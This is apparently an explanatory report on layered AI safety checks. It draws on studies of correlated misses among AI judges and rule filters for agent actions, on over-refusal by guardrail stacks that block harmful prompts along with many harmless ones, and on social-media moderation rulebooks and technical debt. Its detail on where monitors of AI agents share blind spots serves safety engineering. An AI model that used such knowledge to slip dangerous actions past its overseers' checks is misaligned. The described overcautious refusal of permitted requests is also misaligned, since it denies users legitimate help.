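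The filter was this useful partly because the model behind it would have answered most of the harmful prompts. If a developer replaced that model with one that refused 95% of them by itself, the filter could prevent at most 36 answers instead of 510, and it would still block the same 24 safe questions. The filter would be just as accurate, but the case for keeping it at that setting would be much weaker.

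Counts by layer are also useful when a developer changes a stack. In the version of the experiment where Jev also checked replies to requests with middling scores, the stack refused ten safe questions, or 4.0%, down from 10.8%. The filter blocked one, the model refused three, and the reply check blocked six. Without that check, the stack would have refused only four safe questions but answered 47 harmful prompts instead of 40. The developer would have to decide whether answering seven fewer harmful prompts was worth wrongly blocking six more safe questions.

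At these settings, simply raising the original filter's threshold would have worked at least as well as adding the second check. When the researchers raised it until the filter also refused 4.0% of safe questions, the model answered 33 harmful prompts, seven fewer than with the extra check. Adjusting all the thresholds of the two-check version together produced better results than this, but the advantage did not carry over to prompts set aside for testing.

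A live product's ordinary logs can't provide all these counts. Once a filter blocks a request, the model never receives it, so the log records 698 blocks but doesn't show that 188 were redundant. A company could estimate how many blocks are redundant by running a sample of blocked requests through the model and the later checks, without sending anyone the replies. It would need to test the assembled product, because layers can change one another's behavior. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven layers together refused 398, although about 40 of the 400 had passed every layer when each was tested separately.

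## Whether stacked checks fail on the same cases

Karne found that safety monitors tend to miss the requests that the model itself would answer. Two monitors can also miss the same requests, and then the second adds less protection than you would expect from its own score. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that work with data, lists as a key unanswered question whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough for stacking them to provide real assurance.

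### Correlation between two layers

If two layers check the same harmful cases, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, the misses are independent and only the product p₁p₂ remains. When ρ is positive, the layers tend to miss the same cases, and when it is 1, they miss exactly the same ones. When ρ is negative, each layer tends to catch what the other misses, so fewer cases get past both than if the misses were independent.

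A small correlation between layers' errors matters most when each layer misses few cases. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, both miss the same case one time in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 11 in 10,000.

A low correlation can also be misleading, because ρ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. Suppose one layer misses 2% of cases and the other misses 20%, including every case the first one misses. The second layer then adds nothing to the first, but ρ is only 0.29.

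### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers had this problem with ordinary software long before language models had guardrails. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several programmers write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form for its wing slats and flaps, with two programs and an automatic disconnection if they disagreed. The method relies on the programmers making different mistakes.

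*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. All worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

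Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on 99% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer also forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Having the same teachers doesn't explain the shared mistakes, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

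The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate for groups of three programs that works out to about 40 inputs in a million. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer. That is a real benefit, but far smaller than if the programs had failed independently, which would have given about one failure in a million.

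Algirdas Avizienis, a prominent advocate of N-version programming, led the critics. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have prevented most of the faults, and that their own programs had contained few identical ones. Knight and Leveson replied that programs can fail together without having identical faults. In their experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, had caused failures on the same inputs. A NASA group later reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities.

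Difficult inputs alone can produce this pattern, as David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee showed mathematically in 1985. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each of two layers misses 73% of the hard cases and 3% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all cases. If their errors were independent across all cases, both layers would miss the same case 1% of the time. But even if their errors are independent only within each group, both miss 5.4% of all cases, because most of each layer's misses fall on the hard cases.

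Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again. The models have also made it easy to add another safety check, which raises the same question of whether failures are independent.

### Text rules and AI judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) measured how often checks on AI agents' actions miss the same cases. The test used 1,119 labeled actions, such as commands an agent might run on a computer. The correct response was to block 560, allow 379 and give a warning for the other 180.

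One layer was a set of 174 rules, each matching a particular pattern in the text of an action. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose language models that receive a proposed action and allow or block it. Three of the judges were Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and the fourth was GPT-5.5.

The rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, and Opus missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.4% of these actions, and both actually missed 1.3%. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so Haiku and Opus would both miss 1.1% if their errors were independent, but both actually missed 5.2%. By the formula above, the correlation is about 0.43 for the two judges and −0.02, practically zero, for the rules and Opus.

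Opus missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding Haiku caught 30 of those, while adding the rules caught 52, even though the rules alone had a higher miss rate than Haiku alone. A developer who chose the second layer by its individual score would have picked Haiku and caught fewer of the actions Opus missed.

Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. If each independent layer misses 10.5% of cases, n of them together miss 0.105ⁿ. For Haiku and Opus, n has to satisfy 0.105ⁿ = 0.052, so

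n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3.

The two judges therefore catch as much as about 1.3 independent layers would. When two layers have different miss rates, Yang replaces 0.105 with the geometric mean of those rates, √(p₁p₂).

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
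| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |

A value of 1 means complete overlap only if the two miss rates are equal. For Opus and Sonnet, the lowest possible value is 1.12, so their value of 1.21 is close to the minimum. Sonnet missed 49 of the 59 actions that Opus missed.

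The rules and the judges probably share few misses because they work differently. A judge can recognize a dangerous command that matches no pattern, and a rule can block a command that a judge finds plausible. Yang couldn't establish why the judges miss so many of the same cases as each other. Difficult cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

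### Judges from different companies

Using a second judge from another company did little to solve the problem in Yang's test. Yang paired a DeepSeek judge with each of the other four judges on two of the three collections in the test set. These pairs gave between 1.3 and 1.4 equivalent layers, hardly better than two Claude models. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with the rules gave 1.84.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar overlap among nine models from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used a different count, based on the average correlation r between the errors of each pair. For k judges, the number of effective votes is

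k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 effective votes. The result cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation, so adding more judges at the same correlation would never raise it above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentences, the panel did 6.5 percentage points worse than the best judge, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted that judge. Kohli's tasks weren't safety decisions, but the results suggest that the overlap Yang found is a general feature of current language models.

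### A rule pack that added nothing

Yang also added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. (These rates are slightly higher than the earlier ones because they use a stricter definition of a miss.) To measure the effect on a stack, Yang counted the dangerous actions that each of the four possible trios of judges missed and an added layer caught. The totals below add up the counts for all four trios, so one action can count more than once.

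| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The pack made the rules better at catching actions that the judges already caught. Nearly all its new catches came from one collection of test cases, and all four judges had caught every one of those. The list of 50 patterns performed very poorly by itself, but it caught a few actions that a group of three judges had missed.

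The pack made the rules look less independent of the judges. It removed misses that the rules didn't share with the judges and left the shared ones, so shared misses became a larger part of the total. On the cloud-related cases, the rules and GPT-5.5 fell from 1.75 to 1.61 equivalent layers, although together they missed as many actions as before. A developer who monitored only the correlation might conclude that the pack had done harm.

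The result comes from a single pack with fewer than 20 new catches, so other packs may do better. This pack could also be useful in a product without AI judges, or for blocking obvious cases without paying for a judge's decision.

### Counting "send to a human" as a catch

The rules and the judges could also return "review", which sends the action to a person. This result counts as a catch in the 13.4% and 10.5% miss rates, but as a miss under the stricter definition, because the layer itself hasn't stopped the action.

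Whether "review" counts as a catch mattered most for GPT-5.5, which returned it for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if "review" counts, by far the best result, and 9.8% if it doesn't, about the same as Opus.

Yang reports that the definition reversed five conclusions. Besides GPT-5.5's own ranking, these concerned:

- **Its overlap with other judges.** Its misses seemed only weakly correlated with theirs under the lenient definition, but not under the strict one.
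- **Mixing companies.** The apparent advantage of pairing it with a Claude judge fell by half.
- **Adding a fourth judge.** GPT-5.5 added 21 catches to the three Claude judges, but eight of them were requests for review.
- **Comparing pairs.** On one collection, stacks of rules and a judge were significantly better than stacks of two judges in six of 12 comparisons under the lenient definition and in all 12 under the strict one.

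In all five changes, the lenient definition favored the judge that deferred most often. "Reversed" is a strong word for some of them, since a drop from 21 catches to 13 is a change in size rather than direction.

Whether the strict or the lenient definition is appropriate depends on what the reviewer does. In Anthropic's study of manual approval, testers rejected only about 14% of dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better here, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer together would miss about 8.7% of dangerous actions, which is much closer to the strict figure than to the lenient one.

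### What happens to false alarms

Overlap between checks is useful on harmless actions because it limits how many are wrongly blocked. Yang compared the rules with the DeepSeek judge on 246 harmless actions. Each wrongly flagged 17, including six that both flagged, so together they flagged 28. The false-alarm rate was 6.9% for either layer alone and 11.4% for the pair. The pair would have raised about 33 false alarms if their errors had been independent, and 17 if they had overlapped completely.

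The other four judges shared at most one of the rule layer's 17 false alarms. Pairing the rules with one of those judges therefore produces nearly as many false alarms as the two checks' separate totals combined, so the difference that helps the pair catch dangerous actions also adds false alarms. The DeepSeek judge paired better with the rules, because its false alarms overlapped with theirs (a correlation of 0.30) but its misses hardly did (0.06). However, this finding is based on only six shared false alarms, all on harmless commands that resembled data theft or system probing.

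An earlier report, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), tested an older version of the rules with and without an AI judge. The judge checked every action that the rules hadn't blocked, and the more severe of the two verdicts applied.

| Test set | Dangerous actions missed, without and with the judge | Harmless actions flagged, without and with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 300 actions | 5.4%, 0.8% | 2.3%, 9.0% |
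| 630 actions | 6.4%, 0.3% | 2.1%, 4.8% |

On the larger set, where more than half the actions were dangerous, the judge caught 21 more dangerous actions and wrongly flagged five more harmless ones. If an agent took 100,000 actions and only 100 were dangerous, then at the same rates the judge would catch about six more dangerous actions and wrongly flag about 2,700 more harmless ones.

Many of the judge's false alarms came from a lack of context. It flagged routine commands such as copying files to a staging server, a machine for trying out changes before release. Yang suggests giving the judge information about the project's policies and which systems are live. This could reduce false alarms without removing a layer.

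### Uncertain independence and unfamiliar commands

Yang hoped to show that the rules and the judges fail independently but couldn't. The planned test required that a miss by one layer change the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge met that standard, mainly because they shared so few misses. The rules and Opus shared only seven, which is compatible with anything from about 1.7 to 2.5 equivalent layers. Yang therefore concludes only that the test detected no correlation.

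The rules also performed well partly because they had been fitted to much of the material. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the three collections, one used to tune the rules and the other to patch them. In the third, which covered cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, they missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). Even if a layer with that miss rate fails independently of a judge, it lets through about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses.

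A further test used 558 risky scripts from another research team. Under the strict definition, the rules missed 77% of them and the Claude judges missed between 60% and 73%. The misses of the rules and a judge still overlapped less than those of two judges, but they were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The advantage of pairing rules with a judge in the main test may therefore be much smaller on commands that none of the layers handles well.

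Yang also found that the layer labeled "Opus" was two models. The test requested Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases, and in 36 of these the only sign was a field recording which model had replied. Substitutions were most common among the cloud-related cases. Yang doesn't explain them, but Anthropic's fallback sends cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, so another guardrail may have changed the one Yang was trying to measure. The rules remained uncorrelated with Opus whichever version answered.

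None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to the checks, so the results apply to accidental harm and ordinary misuse.

### Harmless requests and the assembled stack

The correlation formula applies only when both layers check the same unchanged text, which was not the case in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack around Vicuna-7B. That stack wrongly refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, although single-layer tests had suggested 60. The layers refused some of the same prompts when tested separately, which should have kept the total down (complete overlap would have given 39), but refusals that appeared only in the assembled stack more than offset this reduction.

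The researchers repeated the test with the similarly outdated Llama-2-7b-chat. It refused half of the 100 harmless prompts before they added any layers, and the full stack refused all 100, so they could not study how the layers combined.

Thresholds also transferred poorly from one kind of text to another. The researchers set one layer, a probe, to block about 1% of general instructions, but in the main test it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones.

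Testing layers one at a time also underestimated how often harmful requests succeed. For six of the layers around Vicuna, the single-layer results implied that 47% of deliberate attacks would succeed, but 57% succeeded against the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the layers are not independent, but say their experiment can't show which pairs of mechanisms caused the shared failures. How easily each request got a harmful answer from the unprotected model explained 71% of the correlation between layers on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2, so a correlation measured with one model may not hold after a developer switches to another.

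## The growth of moderation rules at Facebook and on Reddit

Test results like Yang's describe a stack at one moment, but stacks grow over time. After an incident, someone adds a rule to prevent the next one, and there is seldom a pressing reason to remove it. AI products are too new to show the effects of this growth over ten or fifteen years. Social media platforms have a longer record because they have always had to do content moderation, which means deciding which of their users' posts to remove.

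Platforms first hired moderators to remove illegal material, as Vice reported, and later had them enforce rules against content that might drive users away or cause a public relations crisis. Facebook wrote its rules centrally and paid people to apply them, while Reddit left much of the work to volunteers, who wrote automatic filters.

### Facebook's 1,400 pages

Facebook's public rule on hate speech was once very short. In 2009 the company dropped a reference to racially and ethnically objectionable content from its terms of use and kept a general ban on "content that is hateful", according to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression research group. By 2013 the ban covered "hate speech". Moderators needed more guidance than this, so Facebook also had detailed internal rules, and in April 2018 it published 27 pages of them. Monika Bickert, who ran its policy team, told reporters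 that even people in the same room often define "bullying" or "threat" differently (Fortune, 2018).

Facebook's internal files were much longer. In December 2018, The New York Times' *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* described more than 1,400 pages that a worried employee had given the newspaper. The guidelines on hate speech alone were about 200 pages long. They sorted posts into three tiers of severity and listed six "designated dehumanizing comparisons". The files were dozens of slide decks and spreadsheets from different parts of the company, with no master document.

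Several dozen employees met every other Tuesday to write and revise the rules, trying to reduce hard questions to a yes or no. Facebook then sent the results to moderators, most of whom worked for outside contractors. It wanted them to follow the rules without using their own judgment, so that a post would get the same decision in Manila as in Casablanca. Moderators said they had eight to ten seconds for each post and felt pressure to review about a thousand a day. (A thousand posts at that speed would take less than three hours, so either videos and harder cases filled the rest of the shift or one of the figures is off.)

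Many additions were sensible responses to events. Facebook normally prohibited praise of the Taliban. When the Taliban agreed to a cease-fire with the Afghan government in June 2018, people wanted to welcome it, so Facebook told moderators to allow praise that mentioned it. The cease-fire lasted three days, but an exception like this stays in force until someone withdraws it. Before Pakistan's election in July 2018, Facebook issued a 40-page guide to the country's parties. Moderators were supposed to apply extra scrutiny to one religious party, while the guide described another as "benign".

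Rules written to block one kind of post also blocked others. Facebook once had moderators remove appeals for money to help volcano victims in Indonesia because one of the sponsors was on its internal list of banned groups. In Sri Lanka, where it banned any positive mention of the Tamil rebels, it removed posts commemorating members of the Tamil minority who had died in the civil war. A ban on supporting violent groups and a list that saves moderators from judging each group themselves are both easy to defend, but under these rules a disaster appeal that a listed group had joined was treated as support for the group.

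Other rules were wrong or out of date. Facebook hadn't updated its file on the Balkans since 2016, and it still described the Bosnian war criminal Ratko Mladic as a fugitive seven years after his arrest. One slide on India stated that posts degrading an entire religion were illegal and that moderators should flag them. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar, told the Times that Indian law prohibits such posts only under certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to incite violence.

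The most serious contradiction concerned Myanmar. Facebook had banned praise of Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group that had used the platform to incite violence against Muslims. But in its guidelines on hate speech in Myanmar, it told moderators to leave up posts supporting the group. The Times reported that Facebook corrected the guidelines only after the newspaper asked about them.

Facebook (2018) replied the next day that it had banned Ma Ba Tha in April, six months before the Times first got in touch, and had immediately started removing posts that supported the group. It did acknowledge "one outdated training deck in circulation". The two accounts differ on how much harm resulted, but in both, Facebook had changed the rule in one place and not in another. The repeated rules that Mason found in Claude Code's prompt carry the same risk, although those copies still matched.

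Facebook also rejected the Times's description of its rules as secret and improvised. It said that its fortnightly meetings included human rights experts and former law enforcement officers as well as engineers and lawyers, that it published its policy changes every month, and that reviewers had no quotas. Even if this is all true, a careful process can still produce an unmanageable set of rules, because a committee that considers one proposal at a time can approve hundreds of good ones without checking how they fit together.

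The leaked files are good evidence of how the rules grew, but they don't show how often the errors affected real posts or whether a shorter rulebook would have produced better decisions. An employee who feared that the company was making too many mistakes also chose what to leak. Bickert described the difficulty as a tension between covering every situation and having policies that moderators can apply accurately.

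### Measuring the growth of published rules

Researchers usually can't see internal files like Facebook's, so they measure the rules platforms publish. For *Shifting platform values in community guidelines* (2023), Chan, Su and Shore collected 25,641 archived copies of TikTok's US guidelines from December 2018 to March 2022. Most were duplicates, because web archives save the same page many times.

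The largest change to TikTok's guidelines came on January 8, 2020, when one update lengthened them from 618 words to 2,001. The number of sentences rose by only a third, so the average sentence went from about eight words to about 20, and the text became harder to read by a standard readability score. TikTok had been under growing pressure over safety and privacy before the update, and it made another large addition that December.

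Chan and colleagues also coded each sentence for eight values, such as safety, privacy and fairness, and recorded which values occurred together. Of the 28 possible pairs, 14 appeared together in at least one sentence in December 2018, and 24 did in March 2022. A longer document has more chances to combine any two values, so length may explain much of the increase. Still, anyone revising TikTok's safety policy in 2022 would have had to consider more connections to its other policies than in 2018.

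Some of the new text described responses milder than removal. By March 2022, the guidelines had a section on videos that TikTok allowed but would not recommend in its main feed. This meant TikTok also had to define a second boundary, between videos it would recommend and videos it would only allow. Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model is similarly milder than a refusal and also needs its own definitions.

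TikTok appears to be typical. *Written for Lawyers or Users?* (Nahrgang, Weidmann et al., 2025) compared the guidelines of 89 platforms and found that the largest platforms tended to have the longest and most complex ones. Guidelines also seemed to grow when new regulation arrived, so incidents aren't the only cause. Some of the growth may be harmless or even welcome. When a platform publishes rules its moderators already applied in private, its guidelines get longer but its moderation doesn't get stricter.

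### AutoModerator's pattern rules

Reddit consists of more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Many subreddits use AutoModerator, a program that Chad Birch wrote to help moderate r/gaming and that Reddit adopted across the site in 2015.

A moderator writes a condition and an action for each rule. The condition may be a word or a regular expression (a compact notation for a pattern of characters), or it may concern the author, such as the age of the account. The action can be to remove the post, hold it for a moderator to review, or only report it.

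Moderators of a gardening subreddit might, for example, try to stop fertilizer advertisements by filtering out every post that contains "discount". A week later, the filter removes a question about whether to discount the advice in an old handbook. The moderators restore the post and exempt long-standing members from the filter. Advertisers then switch to other words, so the moderators add those too. By the end of the year, they have a dozen rules and exceptions about fertilizer.

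Any one rule can remove a post, so the rules' mistakes accumulate. If a rule wrongly removes one harmless post in 2,000, hardly anyone will notice. If a subreddit has 100 such rules and their errors are independent, together they will remove nearly one harmless post in 20. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why moderators can be satisfied with every rule and still get constant complaints.

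*Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of how moderators use AutoModerator. The researchers worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 other moderators from some of the site's most popular subreddits, including r/politics, r/space and r/explainlikeimfive, each with millions of subscribers. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how large communities run AutoModerator, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of wrong removals, and small subreddits may manage quite differently.

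Filters remove harmless posts mainly because pattern matching ignores context. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) gives the example of a 2016 discussion of Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women. A filter for obscene words would remove posts that quoted the remark, even though it was the subject of the discussion. Users then had to ask the moderators to reinstate their posts.

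Moderators and programs removed about 22% of all Reddit submissions between March and October 2018, or 17.4 million posts. Many of those posts were spam or broke a subreddit's rules, but if just one removal in 50 was a mistake, about 350,000 harmless posts were removed.

AutoModerator is still very useful. Robert Peck, who moderated the huge picture forums r/pics and r/aww, told MIT Technology Review that it was his most powerful tool. It couldn't analyze the pictures, so he had it check their titles for patterns typical of spam accounts, such as frequent parentheses. A rule like that can save hours of work, but its purpose isn't obvious to anyone who later finds it in the configuration.

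### Why old filters stay

Few moderators can safely edit a long list of regular expressions. In notes on the study by Jhaver and colleagues, Mohanty (2020) writes that experience and technical skill influenced who could change AutoModerator's rules. On r/unpopularopinion, two moderators were responsible for AutoModerator, which was adjusted extensively after the subreddit adopted new rules, according to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019). If both had left, the other moderators would have inherited filters they couldn't easily interpret.

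Old moderation rules often seem to stay in place on Reddit. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes the site as running partly on rules that someone may have written years ago before leaving the subreddit. This is a journalist's aside rather than a measurement, but it fits moderators' incentives. A moderator who deletes an old filter gets little credit if nothing happens and a lot of blame if the spam returns. Keeping the filter does the moderator no harm, since the people whose posts it wrongly removes are mostly strangers, and many of them never complain.

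When a filter keeps spam out of sight, moderators can't easily tell whether spammers are still trying or have given up. They can find out only by checking what the filter has removed lately. Jhaver and colleagues called for audit tools to help with this kind of tuning. *ModSandbox* (2023) describes one, which finds posts that a rule probably removes or allows by mistake and highlights the part of the rule responsible. The researchers compared moderators with and without the tool and found that it helped them locate such errors quickly.

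Reddit is now trying to replace many of these filters. In August 2026 it announced a wider release of Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule, so moderators don't have to list forbidden words. Moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and decide whether a violation leads to a report, a hold or a removal. Reddit had tried the system with more than 700 communities. It plans for Rules Hub and two other tools to eventually replace AutoModerator for enforcement, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

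Reddit acknowledged that Rules Hub wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. One moderator, quoted in a blog post by the design firm ZURB, objected that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of the subreddit's eight rules. Other moderation practices had come to depend on the old filters. A subreddit that automatically removes posts from new accounts may need fewer moderators, so if it drops that filter to welcome newcomers, it may have to find more volunteers.

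### Meta's move toward checks that must agree

In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, said its moderation had become too strict and tried to loosen it. The company said it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of everything people posted, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes.

By these figures, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.2% of all content. Because most posts are harmless, even that low rate meant that 10% to 20% of removals were mistakes.

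Meta responded by raising the level of confidence its automated systems needed to remove a post. It began using large language models for a second opinion on some content before acting, and in more cases it required several human reviewers to agree. For less serious violations, it stopped searching for posts to remove and waited for users to report them. It kept scanning for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams.

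For many posts, Meta thus moved from a stack in which any check could remove a post to one in which a second check has to confirm the first. This usually means fewer wrong removals but more misses. If the old system would have removed 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake, and the second check keeps up 60% of the harmless posts and 10% of the harmful ones, wrong removals fall from 150 to 60 but 85 harmful posts stay up. Whether that is an improvement depends on what those 85 posts contain, so there is good reason to treat insults differently from threats.

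User reports are an unusual kind of confirmation because their reliability depends on who sees the post. The target of an insult may well report it, but probably nobody will report it in a private group whose members all enjoy such insults.

Meta's later figures mostly support its claim to have reduced mistakes. For the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. For the third quarter, it reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. That leaves up to 10% and 13% that were mistaken, still around the lower end of the original estimate of 10 to 20%. The number of mistakes can fall by half while their share of removals changes much less if the company also removes far fewer posts.

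Harm also increased somewhat. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a surge of such posts in March. The share that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. Both shares are small, but the second grew by between 29% and 50% in three months.

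Critics expected worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the changes could let through some 277 million more harmful items a year. The group assumed that Meta would stop all proactive enforcement in the affected areas, so its figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) regretted its initial response, which it had made to what it called "essentially a marketing video" before Meta published the new rules. After reading the rules, it criticized the revised policy on hateful conduct and accused Facebook of a long record of silencing already marginalized people.

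Meta relaxed some of its rules at the same time as it changed how it enforced them, which makes its figures harder to interpret. Its figures for harmful content count only what breaks the current rules. If Meta now permits an insult that it used to remove, leaving the insult up no longer counts as a miss, and removing it would count as a mistake. We therefore can't tell how much of the change in harmful content or in mistakes came from requiring checks to agree.

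### How far the comparison with AI products goes

AI developers also add an exception in one place and forget to add it in another. For example, Claude Code's main prompt allowed help with authorized security testing, but the malware reminder did not. Facebook's two positions on Ma Ba Tha arose in much the same way.

Responsibility for the rules is just as unclear. One Facebook moderator described an office-wide rule to approve any post in a language that nobody there could read, which may have kept calls for ethnic cleansing online in Sri Lanka and Myanmar. Facebook said such a rule would have violated its policies, and an executive blamed middle managers at its contractors. When an AI product wrongly refuses a request, the company that made the model, the developer who wrote the system prompt and the administrator who set the filters can each plausibly blame another.

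Appeals help in both settings, but they reveal only content that was wrongly blocked, not harmful content that was allowed. A Reddit user who asks for a post to be restored also alerts the moderators to a bad filter. Moderators learn about harmful posts that stayed up mostly from reports and scandals. People who use AI products often have no way to appeal. They rephrase the request or give up, and the developer may never find out that the rule was at fault.

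The comparison is weaker for how rules take effect. AutoModerator applies a pattern to the same words in the same way every time, so a moderator can test a new rule on last month's posts and get a reliable result. A language model interprets its rules and may do so differently each time, as Claude Code's subagents did with the malware reminder. Interpretation can make a bad rule less damaging, since a model might have left the Indonesian volcano appeal alone, but it also makes the effect of adding or deleting a rule harder to predict. Reddit's moderators will face the same uncertainty with Rules Hub.

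Posts also exist before anyone moderates them, so Reddit can restore one it removed by mistake. An AI model writes its replies on demand, so if a classifier stops a request before the model starts, there is no reply to restore. Meta can sample published posts to estimate what it missed, while an AI company would have to examine private conversations. Meta's decision to wait for user reports would be hard to copy in a chatbot, because the only person who could report a harmful reply is often the one who asked for it.

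## Technical debt in machine learning and in the GOV.UK chatbot

Reddit's moderators can't easily delete an old filter once other parts of their work depend on it. Software engineers have the same trouble with old code. They call the long-term burden of moving quickly technical debt, a term Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A programmer who copies a block of code instead of reorganizing it may save an afternoon, but anyone who later changes one copy has to find the other. Like a loan, technical debt can be sensible. It becomes a problem when nobody fixes the shortcuts, because each new one makes the earlier ones harder to undo.

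*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that machine learning adds new kinds of technical debt to those of ordinary software. Its warnings are based on experience with live systems rather than experiments. The paper predates today's chatbots, but four of its warnings apply well to stacked guardrails.

### Where the debt comes from

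In ordinary software, a programmer can usually rewrite one part without affecting the rest, as long as it still does what the other parts depend on. Machine learning models mix their inputs, so changing one input can alter how much every other input matters. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and apply it to settings and thresholds too. They also warn that improving one model in a group can make the group less accurate if that model's remaining errors overlap more with those of the other models.

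In a guardrail stack, too, improving one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose a classifier misses ten of 100 harmful requests, and the model behind it refuses nine of those ten. Retraining cuts the classifier's misses to six, but the model answers all six. The classifier now catches 94% of harmful requests instead of 90%, but the number of harmful answers has risen from one to six.

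A correction cascade begins when a team has a model that nearly does what it needs and trains a second model to fix the first one's errors. This is usually quicker than retraining the first model. But the second model learns to correct the first one's particular mistakes, so any change to the first can make those corrections wrong, and the team may then add a third model to correct the second. The system may eventually reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

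ServiceNow, a business software company, describes a short cascade in its product. A filter called TextGuard checks text first, and a larger language model reviews only what TextGuard flags. For suspected attacks, ServiceNow instructs the larger model to accept TextGuard's score unless it is demonstrably wrong. This is reasonable while TextGuard is accurate. If ServiceNow replaced TextGuard with a filter that raised more false alarms, the larger model would still accept the new filter's scores, and many of those alarms would cause harmless text to be blocked.

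Other systems may also use a model's output without the model's developers knowing. Sculley and colleagues call these systems undeclared consumers. For example, a company's fraud team might start reading the log of a chatbot's safety classifier and suspend any account with ten flags. The chatbot's developers might then add a second check and make the classifier far more sensitive, as Anthropic did with the first stage of its weapons classifiers. Chatbot users would notice no difference, but the fraud team would suspend hundreds of innocent customers. Restricting access to the log would have forced the fraud team to ask the developers first.

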